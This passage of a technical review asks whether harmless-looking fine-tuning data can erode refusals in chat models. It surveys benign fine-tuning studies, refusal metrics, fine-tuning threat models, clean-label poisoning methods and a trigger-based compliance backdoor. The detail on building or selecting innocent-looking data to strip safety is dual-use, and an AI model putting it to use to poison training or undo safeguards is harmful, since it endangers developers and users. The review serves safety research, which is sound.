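# Can benign-looking fine-tuning data strip safety behavior from language models?

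## Fine-tuning, refusals and what counts as benign-looking data

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general-purpose model to a house style, a specialist vocabulary or a single narrow task. Several developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the developer trains its own model on them, and the customer can then use the result without seeing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior.

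The models that customers fine-tune usually refuse requests for help with malware, fraud and similar harms, because their developers trained them to. Researchers call such models aligned, though the word has wider meanings elsewhere. A model's safety behavior is its tendency to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, as far as tests can measure it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

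In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, separately on two datasets, neither of which suggests that robbing banks is acceptable. Before fine-tuning, the model refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, it began to lay out a plan. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it still refused.

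### How a model comes to refuse, and how fine-tuning moves it

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up knowledge of poisons, scams and break-ins. Developers then train it on sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and afterwards on human judgments about which of two answers is better. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a study of defenses for fine-tuning services, the provider trains the model on such refusals before any customer data arrives. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as routing, in which the knowledge stays in place and alignment training directs harmful requests toward a refusal instead of an answer. On this view, refusal is a learned response stored in the same weights as the model's grammar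 and arithmetic.

Supervised fine-tuning works on pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$. For every pair the training program computes how improbable the model finds the target answer. If the answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

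A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model already gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The prompt affects these probabilities, but the model usually isn't trained to produce the prompt itself.

The program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate. Researchers often loosely call an example's gradient the direction in which that example pushes the model. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples. Cao and colleagues used 200 steps of eight examples each.

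Fine-tuning adjusts a model to lower its loss on the examples in the training file. If the file holds only recipes or arithmetic, any change in whether the model refuses to help plan a bank robbery is a side effect of fitting those examples.

Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on while the original weights stay frozen (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). A model's layers consist largely of matrices. For a frozen matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the model computes with $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor). With $d = 4096$ and rank $r = 16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. An update this small can still undo refusals,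 as in the bank-robbery example, which used LoRA at rank 16.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who warn about harmless fine-tuning data may mean any of three things, and an experiment that tests one of them well can be useless for testing another.

The most modest claim is that ordinary data weakens safety by accident. Supporting it requires datasets that people really use and that nobody picked for their effect on refusals, a comparison with the same model before training, and more than one training run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which governs chance elements such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on the instruction dataset Dolly fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one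 seed and 82% with another. Cao and colleagues found differences of up to 26 percentage points between seeds. Every model that Fraser and colleagues trained on the ordinary datasets still fulfilled unsafe requests at a rate well above its starting point, so variation between seeds doesn't account for the effect, but a single run could badly misstate its size.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, had a Llama model write its own answers, and trained the model on those. Harmful compliance rose far less than it did with the original answers. Most of the damage therefore comes from something about the unfamiliar answers, rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning (the compression of the weights, the LoRA add-on, the extra training steps).

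A stronger claim is that some harmless examples do far more damage than others. To test it, a researcher picks examples by a stated rule, trains on them, and compares the result with training on an equally large random draw from the same dataset. Without that comparison, a paper can show that its chosen examples weaken a model's refusals, but not that the choice mattered. Guo and colleagues compared random subsets with subsets from the top and bottom of a ranking by gradient, and all of them broke refusals to a comparable degree. This result applies to the models and rankings they tested, and other selection rules may do more damage than a random draw.

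The third claim is that someone can deliberately prepare harmless-looking data to strip safety behavior. Supporting this claim also requires the random comparison, as well as evidence that the examples can pass human or automated inspection and that the person preparing them could do so with the access they would really have. A researcher with access to the model's gradients can use them to rank public examples, but a customer of a closed service can't. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) is more direct evidence about deliberate preparation than a ranking is, because its examples, which pair harmless requests with ordinary answers, are built for the purpose rather than selected from an existing dataset.

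### What "benign-looking" means

Benign-looking data consists of examples in which neither a human reader nor a content filter finds anything harmful. Qi and colleagues tested openly harmful examples, ordinary datasets, and an intermediate set of ten handwritten examples that contained no toxic content but trained the model to put obedience to the user first. Moderation tools did not flag data of this intermediate kind, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the same work. A person who read all ten examples in a row might well object, so they are a poor test of whether data that looks innocent to everybody can remove refusals. Files that carry harmful text in disguise fall outside the definition because anyone who can undo the disguise can find the harm.

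### How researchers measure the loss

Most studies give the model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and report the share it answers. This share is called the attack success rate, which is the standard term even when there was no attack. Studies differ considerably in what they count as an answer.

The simplest way to measure refusals is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues tried a list of 49 phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "As an," and counted any reply without one as a successful attack. This method easily misclassifies replies. When someone asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the fine-tuned model wrote an article concluding that no such link exists. The phrase search scored it as harmful because it contained no apology. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports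 that, in hand-checked samples, a phrase matcher missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model's training. It missed the largest share where the reported refusal rate was already lowest, which exaggerates differences between models.

A second method gives the request and the reply to a classifier, often Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to sort safe text from unsafe, and counts the replies it labels unsafe. Its reliability depends on which replies it classifies. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard's labels matched those of two human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five errors overstated the harm. The retokenization study examined only replies that Llama Guard had labeled unsafe, and just 39 of those 56 gave real harmful help. Both figures can be right because plain refusals are easy to classify and raise the overall agreement, while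 false alarms are concentrated among the flagged replies.

General-purpose language models can also serve as judges, but their verdicts can depend on how their instructions are worded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve wordings with a single judge, and the measured harmful-response rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Some replies also have no clear right label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters could settle on either plain refusal or plain harmful help for only 132 of 240 replies, though the sample was chosen to favor hard cases.

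The third measure is a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each reply, using the developer's usage policy, the request and a rubric. A reply scores 1 if it declines or changes the subject, and 2 if it offers a warning or only general, impartial information. It scores 3 if it engages with the request without due caution but contains nothing glaringly inappropriate, 4 if it contains prohibited content but falls short of what the user wanted, and 5 if it fully complies. Qi and colleagues report both the average score and the share of replies that score 5.

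Here is an invented set of ten replies to ten harmful requests, scored each way.

| Reply | Number | Phrase search | Classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal with an apology | 3 | refused | safe | 1 |
| Warning in the model's own words, no apology | 2 | answered | safe | 2 |
| A single letter, "B" | 1 | answered | unsafe | 1 |
| Vague remarks on the topic, no caution | 1 | answered | safe | 3 |
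| Apology, followed by full instructions | 1 | refused | unsafe | 5 |
| Full instructions | 2 | answered | unsafe | 5 |

The phrase search gives an attack success rate of 60% and the classifier gives 40%. The average score is 2.6, and 30% of replies score 5. Only three of the ten replies would help a criminal.

The gaps between measures are at least as wide in real data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with one pass through the Alpaca dataset. Afterward, 44.6% of its replies contained no refusal phrase, 31.8% received a score of 5, and OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks mainly for toxic or explicit text, flagged 1.8%. All three figures had risen, from 11.2%, 5.5% and zero. A before-and-after comparison using one measure therefore gives some indication of the direction of change, but attack success rates from two papers with different judges are barely comparable.

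### What a loss of refusals is not

The single letter "B" in the table illustrates a problem with measuring safety after fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions whose answers are single letters, and some of the models then answered safety questions with single characters too. Llama Guard classified many of those replies as unsafe. It flagged 49% of replies from the most accurate ARC-trained version of one Qwen model, up from 27% before training, but some of that increase probably reflects lost ability rather than lost safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence alongside any safety score. Cao and colleagues address the problem by having their judges sort replies into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text.

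Fine-tuning can also make refusals collapse while leaving the model's abilities mostly intact. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training on 100 harmless examples raised attack success rates from near zero to as high as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. The model does not seem to forget which requests are harmful. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier, to the internal states of each aligned model, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Although this doesn't show that the models use the information, its presence makes simple forgetting a poor explanation.

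When a model refuses less often, its harmful output may not rise by the same amount, because it can answer an unsafe request with safe advice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Alpaca-trained models complied with unsafe requests more often than they produced unsafe text. In their smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions.

Broader misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained to write insecure code behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. Such a model might suggest violence to someone who asked how to make money quickly, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals does harm when a user asks for it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tracks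 refusals, coherence and ability separately from eight kinds of bad behavior. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no broad misalignment. Tests of refusals and tests of broad misalignment can thus give different results for the same model, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Who controls the training file

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to attack a model through fine-tuning. Two of them involve only data and are easy to confuse.

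A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses every training example, decides how many to include, and uses the finished model. The provider keeps the weights and controls most of the training settings. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, they could set only the number of passes through the data. A malicious customer who wants a model that answers anything has to deceive only the provider. A well-meaning customer has the same control over the data and can do the same damage to the model's safety behavior without realizing it.

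An outsider, perhaps a contractor who helps write the data, slips a few examples into someone else's fine-tuning file. *PoisonForge* (2026) defines one version of this case, in which the attacker can add a small number of examples to an otherwise clean dataset but cannot change the weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. The file's owner will test the fine-tuned model, so the damage also has to escape the owner's notice.

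Both have what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls "training data control." NIST reserves the term clean-label poisoning for attackers who cannot choose the labels on their examples. The idea comes from classifiers, where a label is a category such as "dog." One clean-label method is feature collision, which makes a harmless-looking example resemble a chosen target inside the model. In a chat model, the closest equivalent to a label is the target answer, which a customer can write freely as long as it looks innocent. NIST also grades attackers by knowledge, from those who can only query a system to those who know everything about it, including its defenses. An attacker who designs the data to evade a known defense is an adaptive attacker.

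How widely an experiment's results apply depends on whether the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning file or only part of it. If training on just a hundred selected examples removes refusals, a customer who supplies the whole file could do the same, but an outsider's hundred examples might be mixed with fifty thousand ordinary ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of dilution by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned examples contained openly harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a handful of harmless-looking ones would still work when diluted this way.

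## Clean-label poisoning of image and text classifiers

The idea that a harmless-looking training example can do targeted damage comes from experiments on image classifiers, most published between 2017 and 2020. In these classifiers, most of the layers turn a picture into a representation, which is a list of numbers (2,048 in one popular network), and a final layer uses that list to assign the picture to a class. The final layer is linear, so it divides the space of possible representations with flat boundaries, such as one between dogs and fish.

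A clean-label attacker can add only training examples whose labels an honest person would agree with. Without that limit, an attacker could make an image classifier mistake a particular photo of a fish for a dog by simply adding that photo to the training data with the label "dog," but anyone who checked the labels would catch it.

### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a simple way to do this. The attacker picks a target $t$, the picture that the classifier should get wrong, which never enters the training data. The attacker also picks a base $b$, an ordinary picture from the class in which the target should end up. The poison is the picture $x$ that solves

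$$\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

where $f$ turns a picture into its representation just before the final layer. The first term is small when the poison's representation is close to the target's, and the second is small when the poison's pixels are close to those of the base, so that a person still sees a dog. The number $\beta$ sets how much weight the disguise gets.

A one-dimensional case shows the trade-off. Let each input be a single number, with $f(x) = 10x$, $b = 0$ and $f(t) = 5$. The quantity to minimize is $(10x - 5)^2 + \beta x^2$. Its derivative, $20(10x - 5) + 2\beta x$, is zero at

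$$x = \frac{50}{100 + \beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the poison is $x \approx 0.495$, and its feature value, 4.95, nearly equals the target's. With $\beta = 100$, the poison is $x = 0.25$, which is closer to the base, but its feature value is only 2.5.

Suppose the base class's ordinary training examples have feature values of 1 or less, the target's class has values of 7 or more, and training puts the boundary halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes. Without poison, the boundary is at 4, and the classifier labels the target, at 5, correctly. Adding a poison at 4.95 with the base-class label moves the boundary to about 5.98, past the target. No training example prevents this, because the target isn't in the training data. The poison at 2.5 moves the boundary only to 4.75, so the attack fails.

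In the toy case, where $f(x) = 10x$, an input can match the target's feature value only by being close to the target itself, so a poison cannot look different from its target. A real network is highly nonlinear and takes in many thousands of pixel values, so a picture that looks like a dog can have almost the same representation as a picture of a fish.

Shafahi and colleagues first attacked InceptionV3, a pretrained image network, with every layer frozen except the last so that its representation could not change. They trained the last layer on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poison image. They repeated this 1,099 times with a different target each time, and every attack succeeded. The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2%. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*,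 had used the same frozen network and the same two classes, and Shafahi and colleagues report that the earlier attack succeeded 57% of the time.

The 100% success rate is partly due to the setup. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit them all exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues point this out and do not expect 100% in general.

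A single poison had no effect when every layer was trained, in a test that used a smaller network and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The poison was a correctly labeled frog picture, altered so that the network's representation of it matched that of the target, an airplane. Training hardly moved the boundary between the classes. Instead, it changed the early layers until the poison's representation was back among the other frogs, while the target stayed with the airplanes. The match had depended on a flaw in those layers, which training on the poison repaired.

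To get around this, they made 50 poisons from 50 different base pictures and blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each one. Training could no longer separate the target from all of the poisons, so the target's representation moved to the base class along with theirs. The attack worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs. It failed if they left out the optimization, the variety of bases or the faint copy. It is debatable whether such a picture still counts as clean, since it contains a faint copy of the target.

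### Surrounding the target

A collision also depends on knowing $f$. Two networks can represent the same picture quite differently, so a poison that matches the target in one may be far from it in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore arranged several poisons around the target instead of trying to make each one match it.

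In the one-dimensional case, take two poisons with feature values of 3.5 and 6.5. Both are much farther from the target than 4.95 is, but any boundary that puts both of them in the base class must put 5 there too. A single poison at 4.95 offers no such guarantee, because a boundary at 4.97 would separate it from the target. Zhu and colleagues prove the general version. Every linear classifier that assigns the poisons $x_1, \dots, x_k$ to one class will assign the target to that class exactly when

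$$f(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j f(x_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

that is, when the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs. The set of all such averages is a convex polytope, which gives the method its name.

Zhu and colleagues tested clean-label poisoning on networks that the attacker couldn't inspect. They trained 18 substitute networks on the same pictures as the victim, altered five ship pictures to surround a chosen frog picture in the feature space of all 18, and put the altered pictures into a 500-picture training set for the victim's final layer. About half or more of the attacks succeeded on most of the eight victim networks, whereas feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any of them. When the whole network was retrained, surrounding the target in the last layer alone almost never worked. Surrounding it at several layers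 raised the success rate above 60% for victims that shared an architecture with one of the substitutes, but the attack still did poorly against GoogLeNet, which has a rather different design.

The optimization stops improving once the target is just inside the polytope, and a small difference between networks can then put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed all the weights $c_j$ at $1/k$, which pulls the target toward the center. With full retraining, this raised the average success rate by up to 26.75 percentage points over the convex polytope method. It also cut the time for a full attack on frozen networks from 1,002 minutes to 47, because it no longer had to search for the weights.

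### Attacks that need no collision

The methods so far are rules of thumb about where a poison's representation should lie. One can also state the attacker's problem directly. Let $X$ be the poisons and $\theta^*(X)$ the weights that result from training on the clean data plus $X$. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_X \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(X)\big), \qquad \theta^*(X) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta; X)$$

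where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the target with the wrong label. An exact solution would require a complete training run for every small adjustment to a poison. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, simulated just two training steps ahead and averaged the result over 24 networks at different stages of training, so that the poisons would work whenever they happened to come up.

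When all layers were fine-tuned, MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 pictures, without needing a faint copy of the target. Huang and colleagues plotted the representations and found that the poisons neither collided with the target nor lay among the pictures of the target's class, yet the target still moved to the poisons' side during training. This separation may weaken filters such as deep k-NN, which compare an example with its nearest neighbors. The method also worked on networks trained from scratch, succeeding 40% to 90% of the time when 1% of the pictures were poisons, while feature collision had a 0% success rate in the same test.

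Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper route through the gradient. If the attacker could slip in the mislabeled target, it would push the weights in some direction, and the attacker can look for correctly labeled pictures that push the same way. Write $g_{\text{adv}}$ for the gradient of the loss on the mislabeled target and $g_p$ for the average gradient of the poisons. A small training step on the poisons changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_p$, and so changes the loss on the mislabeled target by approximately

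$$\Delta L_{\text{adv}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_p$$

The attack adjusts the poisons to minimize $1 - \cos(g_{\text{adv}}, g_p)$, where $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient of the adversarial loss on the target and $g_p$ is the gradient of the training loss on the poisons. When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive, so training on the poisons also lowers the adversarial loss, even though the target is not in the training data. The attack does not constrain the poisons' representations, and in the plots from Geiping and colleagues these are spread out like those of clean images.

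Geiping and colleagues prove that training drives the adversarial loss to a stationary point if the gradients stay aligned throughout and the steps are small enough. Continued alignment is a strong assumption, because the attacker aligns the gradients at only one setting of the weights. To check it, they measured the alignment during training from scratch. On average, it stayed positive with the poisons and turned negative without them.

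With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attacks on an 18-layer network trained from scratch, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. When Geiping and colleagues used older objectives in their own procedure, the success rate was 3.75% with Bullseye Polytope's objective and 1.25% with feature collision's. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, gradient matching had an 80% success rate with 0.05% of the images altered.

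### Independent tests

Success rates from different poisoning papers are hard to compare because each group chose its own networks, classes and training settings. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran the attacks under the same conditions. In setups close to the original ones, the feature collision attack succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. When they switched to a more widely used training algorithm and added the usual random flips and crops of the training images, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. They also found that some supposedly clean poisons were visibly distorted, including an unrecognizable image of a cat.

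Their own benchmark limits how far any pixel may change. For the frozen networks, they used 25 poisons in 2,500 pictures, and for training from scratch, 500 in 50,000. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Frozen network, known to attacker | Frozen network, unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
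| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Feature-collision attacks are much less reliable when training updates the layers that produce the representation, but they can still succeed. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, a review by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), concludes that they fail as soon as those layers are updated. The table mostly supports this conclusion, but it is too strong as a general rule. Shafahi and colleagues got their 60% with all layers training. Geiping and colleagues measured 52.5% for the collision objective on a shallow six-layer network trained from scratch, with larger pixel changes. Bullseye Polytope beat gradient matching, 44% to 32%, when Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks from scratch on TinyImageNet, another picture collection, though they ran only 25 trials.

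Later work on defenses also suggests that the early results overstated how well clean-label attacks work. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) reports that running the training images through an off-the-shelf denoising model makes the leading attacks ineffective.

### Words instead of pixels

All the image attacks rely on changing pixels by tiny amounts. Attackers use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel, and thousands of these changes, each too small to see, move the representation a long way. Text doesn't allow such small changes because a word can only be replaced with another word, which may change the meaning, break the grammar or move the representation in the wrong direction. Attackers can't try every combination, since a twenty-word sentence with 60 possible substitutes for each word has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ versions.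 They therefore search for a good version instead of the best one.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, came closest to feature collision in text. They wanted a classifier to mislabel one chosen sentence, such as a negative film review. They swapped synonyms into correctly labeled sentences of the opposite class and kept the versions whose representations moved toward the target while the text stayed fluent and close in meaning. In one case the distance to the target fell from 284.5 to 17.8, slightly closer than the nearest natural training sentence.

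The underlying language model, BERT, was kept frozen, and only a classifier on top of it was trained. The attack's success rate ranged from 93% to 100% across three tasks. For film reviews, 40 poisoned examples were nearly always enough. Human annotators agreed with the labels on at least 99% of the poisoned examples they checked. The discreteness of text therefore makes a collision harder to construct but doesn't prevent one, at least when the representation is fixed and there is a single target.

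In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried a more ambitious attack that would change how a model classifies every sentence containing a chosen phrase. They wanted a sentiment classifier to rate any mention of a James Bond film as positive, using poisoned training examples that never named the film. Fifty of these among about 67,000 training examples flipped 49% of negative test sentences about the film to positive. Fifty examples that did name the film flipped all of them.

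Although these poisons were concealed, they were hardly clean. Many were not fluent English, and one labeled "positive" ended by calling something "a big fat waste of time." Collision also did not fully explain their effect, since many of the poisons had representations farther from the Bond sentences than ordinary training examples did. Wallace and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small language model that generates text. After the model was trained with 150 poisons that never mentioned the iPhone, nearly 20% of its continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative. However, the poisons contained open insults about other phones, so a reader looking for hostile text would have found it.

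Attackers need more poisoned examples when the labels are correct, according to research on triggers, which are words or patterns that make a classifier give the attacker's chosen label whenever they appear. If an attacker puts a trigger into hateful posts and labels them harmless, only the trigger explains the label, so the classifier learns to rely on it. If the posts really are harmless, their ordinary words already explain the label, as Kirci and Gursoy (2025) point out in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta (2023) found that attacks with correct labels needed up to ten times as many poisoned examples as attacks with incorrect ones. Rewording the examples to make their ordinary content less useful to the classifier cut the number needed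 to as little as a fifth.

### What the attacks depend on

The high success rates depend on four conditions, which may or may not hold when someone fine-tunes a chat model.

- The attacker knows the network or can train good substitutes for it. Both polytope methods fell to between 20% and 25% when the substitutes had learned from entirely different pictures than the victim. MetaPoison did better across unfamiliar designs, but against Google's commercial training service, which hides its networks from customers, it succeeded only a little more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

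- The representation stays fixed, or nearly so, while the model trains on the poisons. This matters most for feature collision and least for MetaPoison and gradient matching. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the layers that produce its representations, even with LoRA.

- There is one target, and the attacker has it in advance. When Schwarzschild and colleagues merely flipped the target picture left to right, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time. Aghakhani and colleagues aimed at five photographs of the same car instead of one and reached about 50% on photographs from new angles, which is still a single car. Someone who wants a chat model to stop refusing has to change its response to thousands of requests on unrelated subjects, most of which the attacker has never seen.

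- The poison carries a class label that the attacker wants the target to receive. MetaPoison loosens this condition, since Huang and colleagues could also use altered birds to push another bird out of its own class, though they altered 10% of the training pictures to do it. Chat data has no such labels. The correct answer to a cooking question is a recipe, and a recipe is no use to someone who has asked for malware, so the two requests would have to share something more general than an answer.

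## What theory predicts for refusals

A recipe and a set of malware instructions have little in common except that, in both cases, the model answered. If training on recipes strengthens the general tendency to answer, it may weaken refusals along the way. That idea gives a rough translation of the image attacks into terms that fit a chat model:

| Image attack | Chat model |
|---|---|
| Target: one picture to misclassify | All harmful requests |
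| Base: an ordinary picture from another class | A harmless request |
| Correct label, such as "dog" | An ordinary helpful answer |
| Boundary between two classes | Boundary between refusing and answering |

A feature-collision attacker would look for harmless requests whose representations lie close to those of harmful ones. Training the model to answer the harmless requests should then also move the harmful ones across the boundary from refusal to compliance, just as training on a poison image labeled "dog" made a classifier label a fish as a dog.

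### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a label, which is a single choice, a reply is a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. A reply can start like a refusal and end up helping fully, so the boundary between refusing and answering may not be in one place.

Training that changes the representations can also undo a collision, as it did when Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of an image network. But their training data included correctly labeled pictures from the target's class, so the network had to keep the two classes apart. A harmless fine-tuning dataset usually contains no refusals, so the training loss doesn't reward the model for keeping them. In this respect, a chat model should be easier to change than an image classifier.

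The aims also differ, because someone who wants to strip safety behavior has to change far more replies than an image attacker does, but doesn't need to change any specific one. A general shift toward answering every request would be enough, and it wouldn't require a collision.

Experiments on chat models fit a blunt push toward compliance better than a literal collision, in which the model would start to confuse harmful and harmless requests. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction for perceived harm, and its states during harmful answers and refusals to find a direction for compliance. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the middle layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's states on harmful requests shifted well toward compliance but barely moved along the harm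 direction, and they remained clearly separate from its states on harmless requests. The probe results from Cao and colleagues also count against a collision.

Models that only classify text may behave more like the image networks. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning on harmless data destroyed safety classifiers' internal boundary between harmful and harmless inputs. The refusal rate of one classifier, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to zero.

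### The effect of one training step

The formula behind gradient matching carries over to chat models directly, and it needs no collision. Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the gradient of $L_{\text{harm}}$, the loss on a harmful answer to a harmful request, and $g_{\text{train}}$ the gradient on a harmless training example. A small training step moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{train}}$, and the harmful loss changes by approximately its own gradient times that movement:

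$$\Delta L_{\text{harm}} \approx g_{\text{harm}} \cdot (-\eta\, g_{\text{train}}) = -\eta\,(g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{harm}})$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_{\text{harm}} = (1, 0)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. A training example with gradient $(0.3, 1)$ changes the harmful loss by $-0.1 \times 0.3 = -0.03$, which makes the harmful answer about 3% more probable. An example with gradient $(-0.1, 1)$ changes it by $+0.01$, which makes the answer about 1% less probable. Both examples change the second weight, which might store something about cooking, by the same amount, and their texts could look equally innocent.

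These effects are tiny, but they add up over many steps. If the gradients stayed the same for 100 steps, the example with gradient $(0.3, 1)$ would lower the harmful loss by 3 and make the harmful answer about 20 times as probable.

In practice the gradients change as the weights do. Many experiments also use the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Its first step moves every weight by about the same amount, however small that weight's gradient, so the same example would lower the harmful loss by 0.1 instead of 0.03. Predictions of an example's effect based on inner products of raw gradients can therefore be wrong.

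Guo and colleagues tested the formula's main prediction, that examples with poorly matching gradients should do little harm. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched one computed from openly harmful data, then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 lowest-ranked. Attack success rates were 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for 100 random examples. With another gradient-based ranking, the lowest-ranked examples led to rates of 62% to 71%, and for one version of the model they did more damage than random ones.

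The formula mostly gets the direction right but leaves much of the damage unexplained. This may be partly because a ranking shows only order, so even the lowest-ranked examples could have had slightly positive inner products with the harmful gradient.

### Do harmless updates miss the directions that matter?

If $g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{harm}}$ were always close to zero, training on harmless data would be safe, at least to first order. One argument for expecting this is that a model has billions of weights, and two unrelated directions in so large a space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

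Springer and colleagues (2026) reject this argument in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, but first they make it precise. Suppose safety behavior depends on only $d$ directions out of $n$. On average, a fraction $d/n$ of a random step's squared length then lies in those directions. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that fraction is one eight-millionth.

Real training steps are not random, so we can infer little about them from the average. Springer and colleagues add that a training path can start perpendicular to the sensitive directions and still bend into them.

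They measure damage as the distance between the model's answers and ideal safe ones. They assume that the aligned model starts out matching the ideal exactly. (An appendix relaxes this.) Damage then has no slope at the start and grows with the square of the movement $\Delta\theta$:

$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the model's answers change as the weights move in each direction. The main result holds under three conditions:

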